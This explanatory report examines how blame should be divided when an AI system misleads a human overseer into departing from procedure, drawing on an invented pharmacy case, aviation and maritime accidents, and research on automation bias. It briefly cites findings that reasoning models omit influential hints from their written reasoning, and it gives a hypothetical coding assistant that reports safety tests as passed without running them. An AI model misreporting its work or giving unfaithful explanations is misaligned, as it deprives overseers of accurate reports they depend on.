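# Who is to blame when a human overseer, misled by an AI system, departs from procedure

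## The problem, an example and the terms needed to judge it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks, approves, corrects or stops what the system does. Pharmacists, pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators can all have this role. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for human oversight in safety-critical work: the person can reduce the risk, and the person can bear responsibility if something goes wrong. These reasons conflict when the system misleads the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. That person may rely on a wrong output and leave out a step that the written procedure requires, and somebody gets hurt. An investigator, a manager, a professional regulator or a court then has to decide how much of the fault lies with the person and how much with the organisations behind the system.

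### An invented case

In this invented case, a hospital uses an AI system, supplied by an outside company, to screen prescriptions before a pharmacist releases them. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient whose kidneys work poorly may need a smaller dose. The hospital's procedure therefore requires the pharmacist to open the patient's latest kidney result and recalculate the dose before releasing the order. For one order, the system shows the label "kidney dose verified", but it has used an old result, and the patient's kidneys have got worse since. The pharmacist releases the order without doing the required check. The dose is too high and harms the patient.

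The hospital sets a target of 40 orders an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The required check takes three minutes, so a pharmacist who did it every time could release at most 20 orders an hour. When staff have compared the label with patients' records, they have found it right 199 times in 200. Seven of ten colleagues skip the check when the label appears. The hospital never mentioned old results in its training on the system.

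The pharmacist is the *overseer*, the person whose job is to check the system. The hospital is the *deployer*, which puts the system to use, and the company that built it is the *developer*. The label is a *misleading output* because it gives its reader a false belief that matters to the decision; intent doesn't matter. Releasing the order without the check is a *departure from procedure*, which is any act or omission, wise or unwise, that differs from the written steps. It is a *violation* only if the pharmacist knew it was a departure. The facts so far don't settle this, because a pharmacist who took the label to mean that the system had already done the check might have thought the step was complete.

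Choosing which facts to mention can easily make this case look damning or excusable. "Skipped a mandatory safety check" and "did what most colleagues do, under a target that left no time for the check" are both fair descriptions of the same act. Much of the disagreement over such cases starts with which facts people mention, and some of the rest comes from the word "responsible".

### Six senses of "responsible"

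| Sense | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having done, or failed to do, something that contributed to the harm | The pharmacist released the order; the hospital set the target; the developer's system used an old result |
| Role responsibility | Having duties that come with a position | The pharmacist had to check the dose; the hospital had to train its staff |
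| Answerability | Being someone of whom others may rightly demand an explanation and justification, at fault or not | The pharmacist, the pharmacy's managers and the developer |
| Blameworthiness | Being at fault in a way that makes blame fitting | Still open for all of them |
| Accountability | Having to give an account to a body that can impose consequences | The pharmacist, before the employer and the professional regulator |
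| Liability | Having a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty | Depends on the law that applies |

Some philosophers use these words differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson uses "accountability" for the practice of making moral demands on one another and responding adversely when someone fails to meet them. This practice needs no board or regulator. David Shoemaker uses "answerability" for assessments of a person's evaluative judgments. The rest of this report uses the table's meanings.

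A person can have one of these responsibilities without another. The laboratory technician who correctly filed the old kidney result on the day of the test is part of the causal history of the injury, because the system could not have used the result otherwise, but the technician did nothing wrong. The colleagues who skip the check fail in the same role duty as the pharmacist did, but so far their omissions have harmed nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether the pharmacist deserves more blame than these colleagues. Andrew Khoury, whom the same encyclopedia entry cites, holds that people are blameworthy only for the moral quality of what they will, never for the results. On his view, the patient's injury does not make the pharmacist more blameworthy, although it gives the hospital much more to explain.

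Omissions raise a further puzzle, since it is not obvious how something that did not happen can cause anything. One reply in the philosophical literature is that responsibility does not require causation in the strict sense. On this view, a person can be responsible for a harm because it would not have occurred if they had acted. The pharmacist's omission meets this condition if the latest result was available and the recalculation would have given a lower dose.

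A person with a good excuse is still answerable for what they did. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay shaped the modern debate, pointed out that others can still demand due regard from someone who injures another by an unforeseeable accident. The excuse shows only that the person did not ignore that demand. So the hospital is entitled to ask the pharmacist why the check did not happen, and may find the answer satisfactory. The question does not imply guilt, though it can feel as if it does.

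American aviation rules separate finding fault from punishing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, lets pilots and others report their own lapses to a confidential scheme run by the space agency NASA. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) explains that the FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the report was filed within ten days, and other conditions are met. One of these is that there was no accident, so if a hospital copied the rule word for word, the pharmacist probably would not qualify, though the colleagues who skipped the check harmlessly might if their lapses were inadvertent.

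A person can also be liable without being blameworthy. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by Working Group E of GAIN, an aviation industry and government network, people are negligent if they owe others a duty of care and fall below the reasonable standard of skill, and they must pay for the resulting harm. The guide also quotes the legal scholars Robinson and Grall, who argued in 1983 that a merely negligent person is arguably neither blameworthy nor deterrable, because they are unaware of the danger. If both positions are right, the pharmacist might owe damages but deserve no moral blame.

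### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness is the sense that causes most of the trouble. Philosophers usually accept two conditions for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each as necessary, and the two together as sufficient, for moral responsibility, and so for being open to blame when the act was wrong.

The *control condition* requires that a person have enough freedom over the act. A man shoved into a shelf is not to blame for the bottles he breaks. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person be aware enough of the act and what it involves. Suppose John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill under Mary and she breaks her arm. He is not to blame for her injury unless his ignorance is itself his fault.

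The pharmacist had control over this single order in the ordinary sense, because nothing prevented opening the result. Over a whole shift the situation was different. A check takes three minutes and the target allows 90 seconds per order, so a pharmacist who checked every order would complete only half the target number. Pressure of this kind can reduce control to different degrees, and the two conditions, as philosophers state them, do not include a way to measure how much.

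Faas and colleagues studied an extreme version, in which the system leaves the overseer almost nothing to decide. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in trouble and had to choose among six actions, while a simulated AI blocked none, two, four or five of them. In the last video every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action left felt less responsible than the others, and also felt that they knew less and had caused less. The researchers found no difference in felt responsibility among participants with two, four or six actions available. The participants were volunteers without drone expertise and had nothing real at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Still, the result fits the two conditions well. It also bears on the pharmacist, who had a real alternative and so was not in the position of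 the participants with one action, even if the target made that alternative harder to choose.

Whether the pharmacist knew enough to be blamed is harder to judge. The encyclopedia's entry lists four things that a blameworthy person must arguably be aware of: what they are doing, what makes it wrong, what may come of it, and what they could do instead. The pharmacist knew that an order was going out and presumably knew that a check existed, but did not know that the label rested on an old result, so the case seems similar to that of John and the light switch.

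But the missing check would have supplied that knowledge. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an act or omission a "benighting act", one that leaves the person ignorant of the wrong they go on to do. Most philosophers think ignorance does not fully excuse people who are to blame for it. So the question shifts from the release of the wrong dose to the earlier decision, or habit, of trusting the label.

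Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have defended versions of a strict view, on which a person is to blame for a benighting act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or if their ignorance of its wrongness resulted from a still earlier act that they knew was wrong. Few careless people would be to blame by that test. A pharmacist who sincerely believed that the label had replaced the check would almost certainly not be. Other philosophers find this far too lenient. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never came to mind. On the more demanding versions of this second view, it matters what the pharmacist could and should have realised. The 199 correct labels in 200 and the omission in the training are then evidence of what anyone in that job could have been expected to suspect.

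The practical tests in the later steps mostly follow the second view. The GAIN guide, for instance, defines negligence by the harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen. This makes the tests usable, since nobody can observe what the pharmacist was thinking. But it also lets an institution find fault in cases where a strict philosopher would not.

### Where just culture came from

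Even correctly assigned blame can do harm, because people who expect punishment stop reporting their mistakes. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, as Hooey recounts, a United Airlines crew had made an identical mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which had no means of warning other airlines. NASA and the FAA set up the reporting scheme in April 1976, with conditional immunity to encourage people to report lapses that, in the words of SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, "might otherwise not be known about". The British psychologist James Reason later supplied the theory. An obituary in Vertiflite (2025) credits his 1997 book with the first fully developed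 account of a *just culture*, one that does not punish honest mistakes but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Reason (1998) argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that an industry with few accidents cannot learn enough from them, so it has to learn from incidents and near misses, which it hears about only if its staff are willing to report them. He did not want a general amnesty, and in his foreword to the GAIN guide he objected that the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s failed to confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly took dangerous risks.

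Denmark is the guide's best example. After a change in the law in the early 2000s protected those who reported, the number of reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Immunity cannot explain the whole increase, because the same reform made it an offence not to report. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, the most comparable category, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, though even that threefold rise provided a lot of information that nobody had before.

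### The double bind

Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, thinks that AI advice will put this settlement under strain. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) he describes a pilot who ignores an AI system's advice, trusts their own judgement and has an accident. He then describes a pilot who follows the advice, which turns out to be unsafe, and has an accident too. In both cases it will be easy to blame the pilot, and in both it may be unfair. Kirwan calls this a double bind, a term from psychology for a situation in which either choice brings blame. (The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has a related name, the "moral crumple zone", for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had little control.)

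The pharmacist's bind is a little different. The pilot in an emergency may only be able to choose between following and ignoring, whereas the hospital's procedure offered a third option, which was to look. But looking took twice the time available. A pharmacist who looked every time would have had to explain the unfinished orders, and a patient who waited too long for a drug could also have been harmed. The pharmacist is therefore caught between the procedure and the target, and the label makes this tolerable from day to day.

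Kirwan also worries about what professionals will do once they see the trap. Some may avoid the system, and others may agree with it whenever the situation is unclear, because agreement looks safer afterwards. They may also stop being candid in reports, since a lawyer can use a controller's written admission that they thought the AI might be right but preferred their own experience. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, Baumgartner and Malakis (2023) add that air traffic controllers receive no formal training on machine learning, and that it is hard to blame people for decisions that match their training. The pharmacist could make the same argument about old results.

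All this rests more on reasoning than on observation. The more autonomous assistants Kirwan had in mind did not yet exist in aviation, so he could not survey staff who worked with them. Instead, three specialists judged how an AI assistant might change the answers to the 48 items in a safety-culture questionnaire. He calls the results speculative because three experts are a small sample. His nearest real precedent, the Boeing 737 Max crashes, involves conventional automation. After the first crash, some pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. The need to change the design was accepted only after the second crash.

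Judging the pilot before examining the design invites that mistake, and so does excusing the pilot before establishing what happened. The first steps are to reconstruct the event, identify the kind of departure, and then assess whether it was reasonable to rely on the output. The just-culture tests come next because they depend on both the kind of departure and whether the reliance was reasonable. The inquiry then turns to the deployer and the developer, and to whether the AI system itself can bear blame. After every candidate has been considered, it makes sense to divide the blame, ask how courts and professional regulators would assign fault, and choose the consequences.

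## Reconstructing the event and identifying the kind of departure

An investigation should start with a timeline of what the overseer could see, what they knew and what they could still do at each moment before the harm. These are separate questions. If the newer kidney result was already in the patient's record, the pharmacist could have seen it but may not have known it existed.

When several people are involved, each needs a separate timeline, because a single merged one makes it easy to blame one person for ignoring something that only another person knew. Johnson's (2004) *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* re-examined the official account of a mid-air collision, beginning with a more detailed timeline from the perspective of both crews and the air traffic controller.

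### Records and testimony

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows why an investigator needs records as well as memories. On 10 June 1995 the ship, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS receiver's antenna cable came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so the autopilot steered by the estimate for the rest of the voyage while wind and sea pushed the ship west.

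No officer noticed the switch, so none could tell the investigators when it happened. The investigators found the time in the printout of an automatic logger on the bridge, which took course and speed data from the GPS receiver. From 13:11 on the first day, the logger recorded courses alternating between 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336°. The printout also supported the navigator's testimony that the equipment worked perfectly when he tested it before departure, because the first interruption came after the ship had left the pier.

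Other testimony fit the evidence less well. The chief officer said that on the second afternoon he had twice compared the GPS position with that of Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was far off course, and the NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C was faulty. It concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The chief officer may not have been lying, since people describing a routine task often remember what they usually do rather than what they did that time.

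Records can also mislead. The officers had plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver that also fed the electronic map. The plots looked like careful checking, but they would have matched the map even if the GPS positions were wrong. An investigator of an AI system should be just as wary of a log entry such as "confirmed by user", which may mean that the overseer looked at independent evidence or only that they clicked a button.

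In the hospital case, the investigator needs the exact screen that the pharmacist saw, because the pharmacist could have noticed the date of the kidney result if it appeared in small type beside the label. The system's logs should show which result it used and when a newer one became available. The hospital's records should show what the pharmacist opened and for how long, how many orders were waiting, how many staff were on duty, and which version of the procedure was in force.

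If the AI model's version or settings have changed since the accident, running the same order through it again tests a different system. Some AI systems also answer the same question differently on different runs, so even the original version might not reproduce the output. The hospital should therefore save the original input and output immediately, whether or not the law requires it to keep logs.

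Investigators may want to ask the system why it went wrong. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people who oversee AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) should review both the logs and the justifications the system produced for its choices. They also list inspection among the points where this kind of oversight can fail.

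A log entry deserves more weight than an AI system's later justification, because the entry normally dates from the event. When someone asks a language model about its earlier behaviour, it generates new text from the question and any records available to it, and this text can be plausible but false. Even reasoning that a model writes before it answers can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an explanation written after an accident is still only a lead to check. For example, if the system's explanation is that the newer kidney result had not yet arrived, the laboratory's records can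 confirm or refute it.

### Judging a decision when the ending is known

An investigator with perfect records still knows the outcome, which the overseer did not. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once one knows an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about the result and told the others that one of the four had happened, varying which one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. Those who were told no result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as though they did not know the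 result, and the bias remained.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of what the person knew. Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested for it in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw only one version. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points.

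Both biases would make the pharmacist seem more blameworthy. Hindsight bias makes it seem that anyone would have suspected the kidney result was old, although staff had almost always found the label right. Outcome bias makes the skipped check look worse than identical omissions by colleagues whose patients were unharmed. A hospital could reduce outcome bias by using the anaesthetists' design. It would mix the order with others, remove the outcomes and ask pharmacists from elsewhere to rate how staff had handled each one. Whether bad luck should add to a person's blame anyway is the problem of moral luck, which matters when deciding what consequences the person should face.

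The *Royal Majesty* investigators avoided hindsight at one point but came closer to it at another. Nearly two hours before the grounding, the crew of a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship they saw in the wrong place. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the officer on watch did not respond, even though the call now sounds like a missed warning. Its reasons were that the call lacked urgency, came in the middle of a conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position some 17 miles from where he believed the ship to be.

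The same report also points out that he would have seen Nantucket if he had increased the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles. That is useful for preventing the next accident, but it doesn't explain why he saw no reason to change the range while the electronic map put the ship within 200 metres of its planned route. To judge him fairly, the investigator has to ask which signs would have seemed strange even to someone who trusted the map. There were several. He failed to find a buoy he expected. Lookouts reported red lights that ships on that route did not normally see and, in the last quarter of an hour, blue and white water dead ahead.

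### Errors and violations

Once the timeline is clear, the investigator can classify the departure. The usual starting point is Reason's *Human Error* (1990), which separates failures to carry out an intention from failures in the intention itself. In a *slip*, attention fails and the person does something they did not mean to do, such as releasing the order next to the right one on the screen. In a *lapse*, memory fails, as when a pharmacist means to open the kidney result after a phone call and then forgets. In a *mistake*, the person does what they intended but the plan is wrong, for instance because they believe the label counts as the required check. In a *violation*, the person knowingly departs from procedure but need not mean any harm.

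Violations also come in different kinds. A *routine* violation is a short cut that has become normal in a group. A *situational* violation occurs when time, equipment or staffing makes it difficult or impossible to do the job within the rules. An *optimising* violation serves a personal aim, such as excitement, relief from boredom or an early finish. One act can fit more than one description, and short cuts that start under pressure often become routine.

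*Organizational Controls and Safety* (Reason, Parker and Lawton, 1998) allows for correct violations, in which a rule does not suit the situation and following it would have been worse. A common example comes from the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The emergency procedure sent workers to the accommodation block, where many of them died, and many of the survivors had ignored it and jumped into the sea. A pharmacist who skipped a three-minute calculation to release an antidote for a patient who might die within two minutes would have a similar defence. The defence has to rest on what the person knew at the time, because a reckless short cut can also end well.

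In *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations that Fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker points out that people are blamed for failing to adapt when they stick to a procedure that does not fit, and for departing from procedure when they adapt it unsuccessfully. He concludes that organisations should help staff judge when to adapt, not just press them to comply. This is a good argument against treating every departure as misconduct. It is weaker where a rule coordinates several people, because someone who sees only their own part of the situation may not know what the rule prevents.

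### How written rules and practice drift apart

Routine violations are hard to judge because they rarely look like violations to the people who commit them. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes *practical drift*, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Snook studied a 1994 disaster in which American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own work and assumed that the others still followed them as written. Something similar could have happened at the hospital. The developer may have designed the label assuming that a pharmacist would still check the dose, while the pharmacists took the label as a reason not to check.

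Drift is also hard to see from accidents alone. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a presentation by a NASA researcher (Barshi, 2025), argues that safety policies drawn only from failures are based on a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. Barshi also credits human ability with keeping flights safe almost 629,000 times for every accident. The sampling argument doesn't depend on this claim, which the figures can't support because they don't show how many of those flights would have ended safely without any human intervention.

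The hospital's investigator should therefore also look at labelled orders that harmed nobody. An investigator who looks only at the injury will find a skipped check followed by harm. A month of orders would show that most pharmacists skip the check, nearly always without harm. That wouldn't make the practice safe. Each skipped check that ends well makes the next one seem more reasonable, so drift can continue until the label is wrong.

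### The officers of the *Royal Majesty*

The NTSB's findings are detailed enough to try sorting the officers' conduct into Reason's classes, though the NTSB did not do so itself. The depth alarm is the simplest example. At sea, the officers normally set it to sound when less than three metres of water lay under the keel, but investigators found it at zero, the setting for harbours. Somebody probably forgot to change it, which would be a lapse. At the normal setting, it might have warned the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

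The officers failed to notice the GPS receiver's warning through inattention, so this error was closest to a slip. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what the letters meant, and they read positions from this receiver every hour. But the receiver was in the chart room, away from the main console, and they had often seen the same letters during brief signal problems.

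The chief officer made a mistake. On the evening of the accident he was looking for the buoy that marks the entrance to the shipping lanes, and the radar showed a target at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. The target was probably a different buoy, many miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he later explained that the displays had made it seem unnecessary to confirm it. The investigators thought he probably did not know he had the wrong buoy.

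The second officer, who took over the watch, committed a violation. He never saw the next buoy, and the master's standing orders required him to report that. Instead, he said he had seen it both times the master asked. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. The misleading display may explain why the lie seemed harmless to him, but the lie was not a mistake, because he knew he had not seen the buoy. It also deprived the master of a chance to discover the display's error.

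One of the most important omissions, the officers' failure to compare GPS with Loran-C, broke no written rule. The company required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not tell them how or require that comparison. The NTSB rightly considered the omission poor seamanship. Investigators who looked only for broken rules would have missed both the omission and the weakness in the rules.

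The official probable cause had four parts: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them properly, flaws in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The autopilot's manual had described the navigator as an "overseer" and warned that he might lose interest in watching a system that worked faultlessly.

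### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes the last minute before the collision almost second by second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

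| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Begin to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which they begin about two seconds later | |
| 33 | Copilot points out the advice to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
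| 29 | Acknowledge the controller | | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | | Report their TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 8 | TCAS advises a steeper climb; copilot again points out the advice to climb | | |

The separate columns show what each person knew at the time. The Tupolev crew began to descend in the same second that TCAS advised a climb, so they were following the controller's instruction, the only one they had. They departed from procedure by continuing to descend after the advisory. About 30 seconds before the collision, the pilot pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. It looks as if the pilot hesitated and the repeated instruction ended the hesitation, though the recordings cannot prove it. The controller received no report of either TCAS advisory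 until the Boeing crew reported theirs, 13 seconds before the collision.

The crew heard the advice and discussed it, so this was neither a slip nor a lapse. It was a violation if they knew that TCAS took priority over the controller, and a mistake if they believed that the controller took priority. The instructor's remark that the controller was guiding them down fits a mistake better.

The rules made that mistake easier. The BFU found that the international rules, and the national and company instructions that followed from them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Yet FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported Eurocontrol's position that such an advisory takes precedence over everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground. It also quoted the BFU as writing that the system's design allows only one response to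 an advisory, which is to follow it. The Boeing pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, while the Tupolev operator's programme combined classroom teaching with practical training on an aircraft on the ground.

The rule was strict for a good reason. Germany's official flight information warned pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, because the system might be coordinating with another aircraft without their knowledge. The Tupolev crew's descent was dangerous because the Boeing crew were following their own advisory to descend. Dekker's sympathy with local adaptation is least persuasive for rules of this kind.

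The controller noticed the conflict late, and he was working alone while a colleague rested. The BFU found that the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated this arrangement on quiet nights for years, which looks much like practical drift with management's consent. According to Kirwan's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, the collision and one on a runway in Milan the year before convinced air traffic organisations that written procedures and formal safety management were not enough by themselves.

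At Überlingen the automated advice was right and the human instruction was wrong, whereas on the *Royal Majesty* the automation misled people. An investigator therefore learns little from being told that someone "trusted the machine" or "overrode" it. The kind of departure depends on what the procedure required at that moment and what the person believed it required.

### How a misleading output leads to a departure

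A misleading output can produce a departure in at least four ways, and each tends to leave the overseer with a different belief.

| What the output does | Example | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a required check seem unnecessary | An AI system marks a chest scan as normal, and the radiologist skips the required comparison with an earlier scan | Violation, if the radiologist has the rule in mind |
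| Reports a check as done that was not | A coding assistant reports that a program passed its safety tests, which it never ran, and the engineer releases the program | Mistake |
| Recommends an act outside procedure | A maintenance assistant advises restarting a machine before the required inspection, and the technician does so | Violation if the technician knows the rule, otherwise a mistake |
| Hides facts that would have triggered a procedure | A summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, and the nurse never starts the allergy procedure | Mistake, perhaps one that the nurse had no way to detect |

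The *Royal Majesty*'s displays worked in two of these ways. They made confirming the first buoy seem unnecessary, and the main console did not show that the positions had stopped coming from satellites.

The label could have misled the pharmacist in three ways. It made the check seem unnecessary, marked the dose as verified when nobody had compared it with the latest result, and hid the age of the result the system had used. Which of these effects mattered depends on what the pharmacist believed.

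On the facts so far, the act looks most like a routine violation under situational pressure. The procedure required the pharmacist, not the system, to do the check, but most colleagues skipped it, and the target left no time to do it on every order. Nothing suggests a personal aim, so it was not an optimising violation. Nor was it a correct violation, unless this patient needed the drug too urgently to wait three minutes. But if the pharmacist believed that the label completed the required step, the act was a mistake, and if the pharmacist meant to open the result and forgot, it was a lapse.

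The investigator can look for evidence that separates these explanations. A pharmacist who always did the check on unlabelled orders, and who had told a new colleague that the label replaced it, probably made a mistake. One who had complained that there was no time for the check probably knew that it was still required. If the pharmacist ticked a box on the release screen to confirm having personally recalculated the dose, the case is more like that of the second officer who reported a buoy he had not seen. Remarks and records from before the accident deserve more weight than later explanations, when the pharmacist has a job to protect and the hospital has a reputation. If the evidence still fits both a violation and a mistake, the investigator should keep both possibilities open rather than settle on the harsher one because a patient was hurt.

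## Judging whether it was reasonable to rely on the output

The pharmacist's obvious defence is that the label was wrong and anyone might have believed it. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The output was false.
2. The pharmacist believed it.
3. The belief was reasonable.
4. A person who acts on a reasonable false belief is not to blame for the result.
5. So the pharmacist is not to blame for the patient's injury.

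The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who still blames the pharmacist has to reject at least one of them. Most disputes will be about whether the belief was reasonable, but the other premises also need some revision.

### What the label meant and what the pharmacist believed

The developer could argue that the output was true, since "Kidney dose verified" might mean only that the software had compared the dose with a kidney result on file, which it had. But a literally true statement can still mislead, and a pharmacist needs to know whether the dose suits the patient now, so the pharmacist's defence still holds. The timing of the newer kidney result matters more. If the laboratory filed it after the pharmacist released the order, the required check would have found nothing wrong, and skipping the check made no difference to the patient.

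It is harder to establish that the pharmacist believed the label, because people sometimes act on outputs they would not consider sufficient evidence. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then stated in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pharmacist who later claims to have believed the label may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

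The defence also depends on what the overseer believed. Believing that a dose is correct is different from believing that the required check has been done, and people often carry out checks that they expect to find nothing. The defence is much stronger for a pharmacist who took "verified" to mean that the system had already done the check than for one who was wrongly sure of the dose but knew that nobody had checked it.

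### One order and a whole shift

Staff have found the label right 199 times in 200. With nothing else to go on, the label on a single order therefore has a 99.5% chance of being right, and it would be odd to call someone unreasonable for believing it.

At 40 orders an hour, a pharmacist releases 320 orders in an eight-hour shift. If every order carries the label, the expected number of false labels is 320 × 1/200, or 1.6. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (199/200)³²⁰, or about 80%. A pharmacist who trusts every label will therefore probably be wrong at least once during the shift, even though each label is almost certainly correct.

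These two conclusions are compatible. In a similar puzzle, the preface paradox, an author can have good grounds for every statement in a book and also for thinking that the book contains a mistake somewhere. The author may have no way to find the mistake, but the pharmacist could have checked for one by opening the kidney result.

So the pharmacist can defend trusting this one label more easily than habitually releasing whatever carries it. Defending the habit means defending its total results, which include 1.6 false labels a shift for one pharmacist and 16 for ten. Some of those errors will be harmless because the newer result would not have changed the dose, but the hospital requires the check because others will be harmful.

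The pharmacist could not check every order and still meet the target, but could have chosen which ones to check. The label's average accuracy is a poor guide to that choice, because a system that uses old results will mostly make mistakes about patients whose kidneys have changed. Suppose that two patients in every 200 have recently got worse, and that the one false label always belongs to one of them. The label is then wrong for half of those patients. A pharmacist who could see that a patient had just arrived with severe dehydration, which can damage the kidneys, had no good reason to apply the 99.5% figure to that patient.

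The figure may also be imprecise. If staff made only 200 comparisons and found one error, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate extends to about 2.75%, or nearly nine false labels a shift. An individual pharmacist would struggle to detect a higher error rate, because most false labels go unnoticed when most people skip the check, but the hospital could have detected it by checking a sample of labels.

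### How people respond to wrong advice from a machine

Whether reliance was reasonable also depends on how much one can expect of a competent person faced with a convincing wrong output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two common forms. These are errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows an incorrect output. Although the pharmacist skipped a check, the error was one of commission because the pharmacist acted on a false label.

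Skitka describes the classic experiment, from the late 1990s, in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. The flights included 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

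On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Yet the aid improved overall performance from about 84% correct responses to about 89%. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so correcting an inflated opinion of it would not have helped them.

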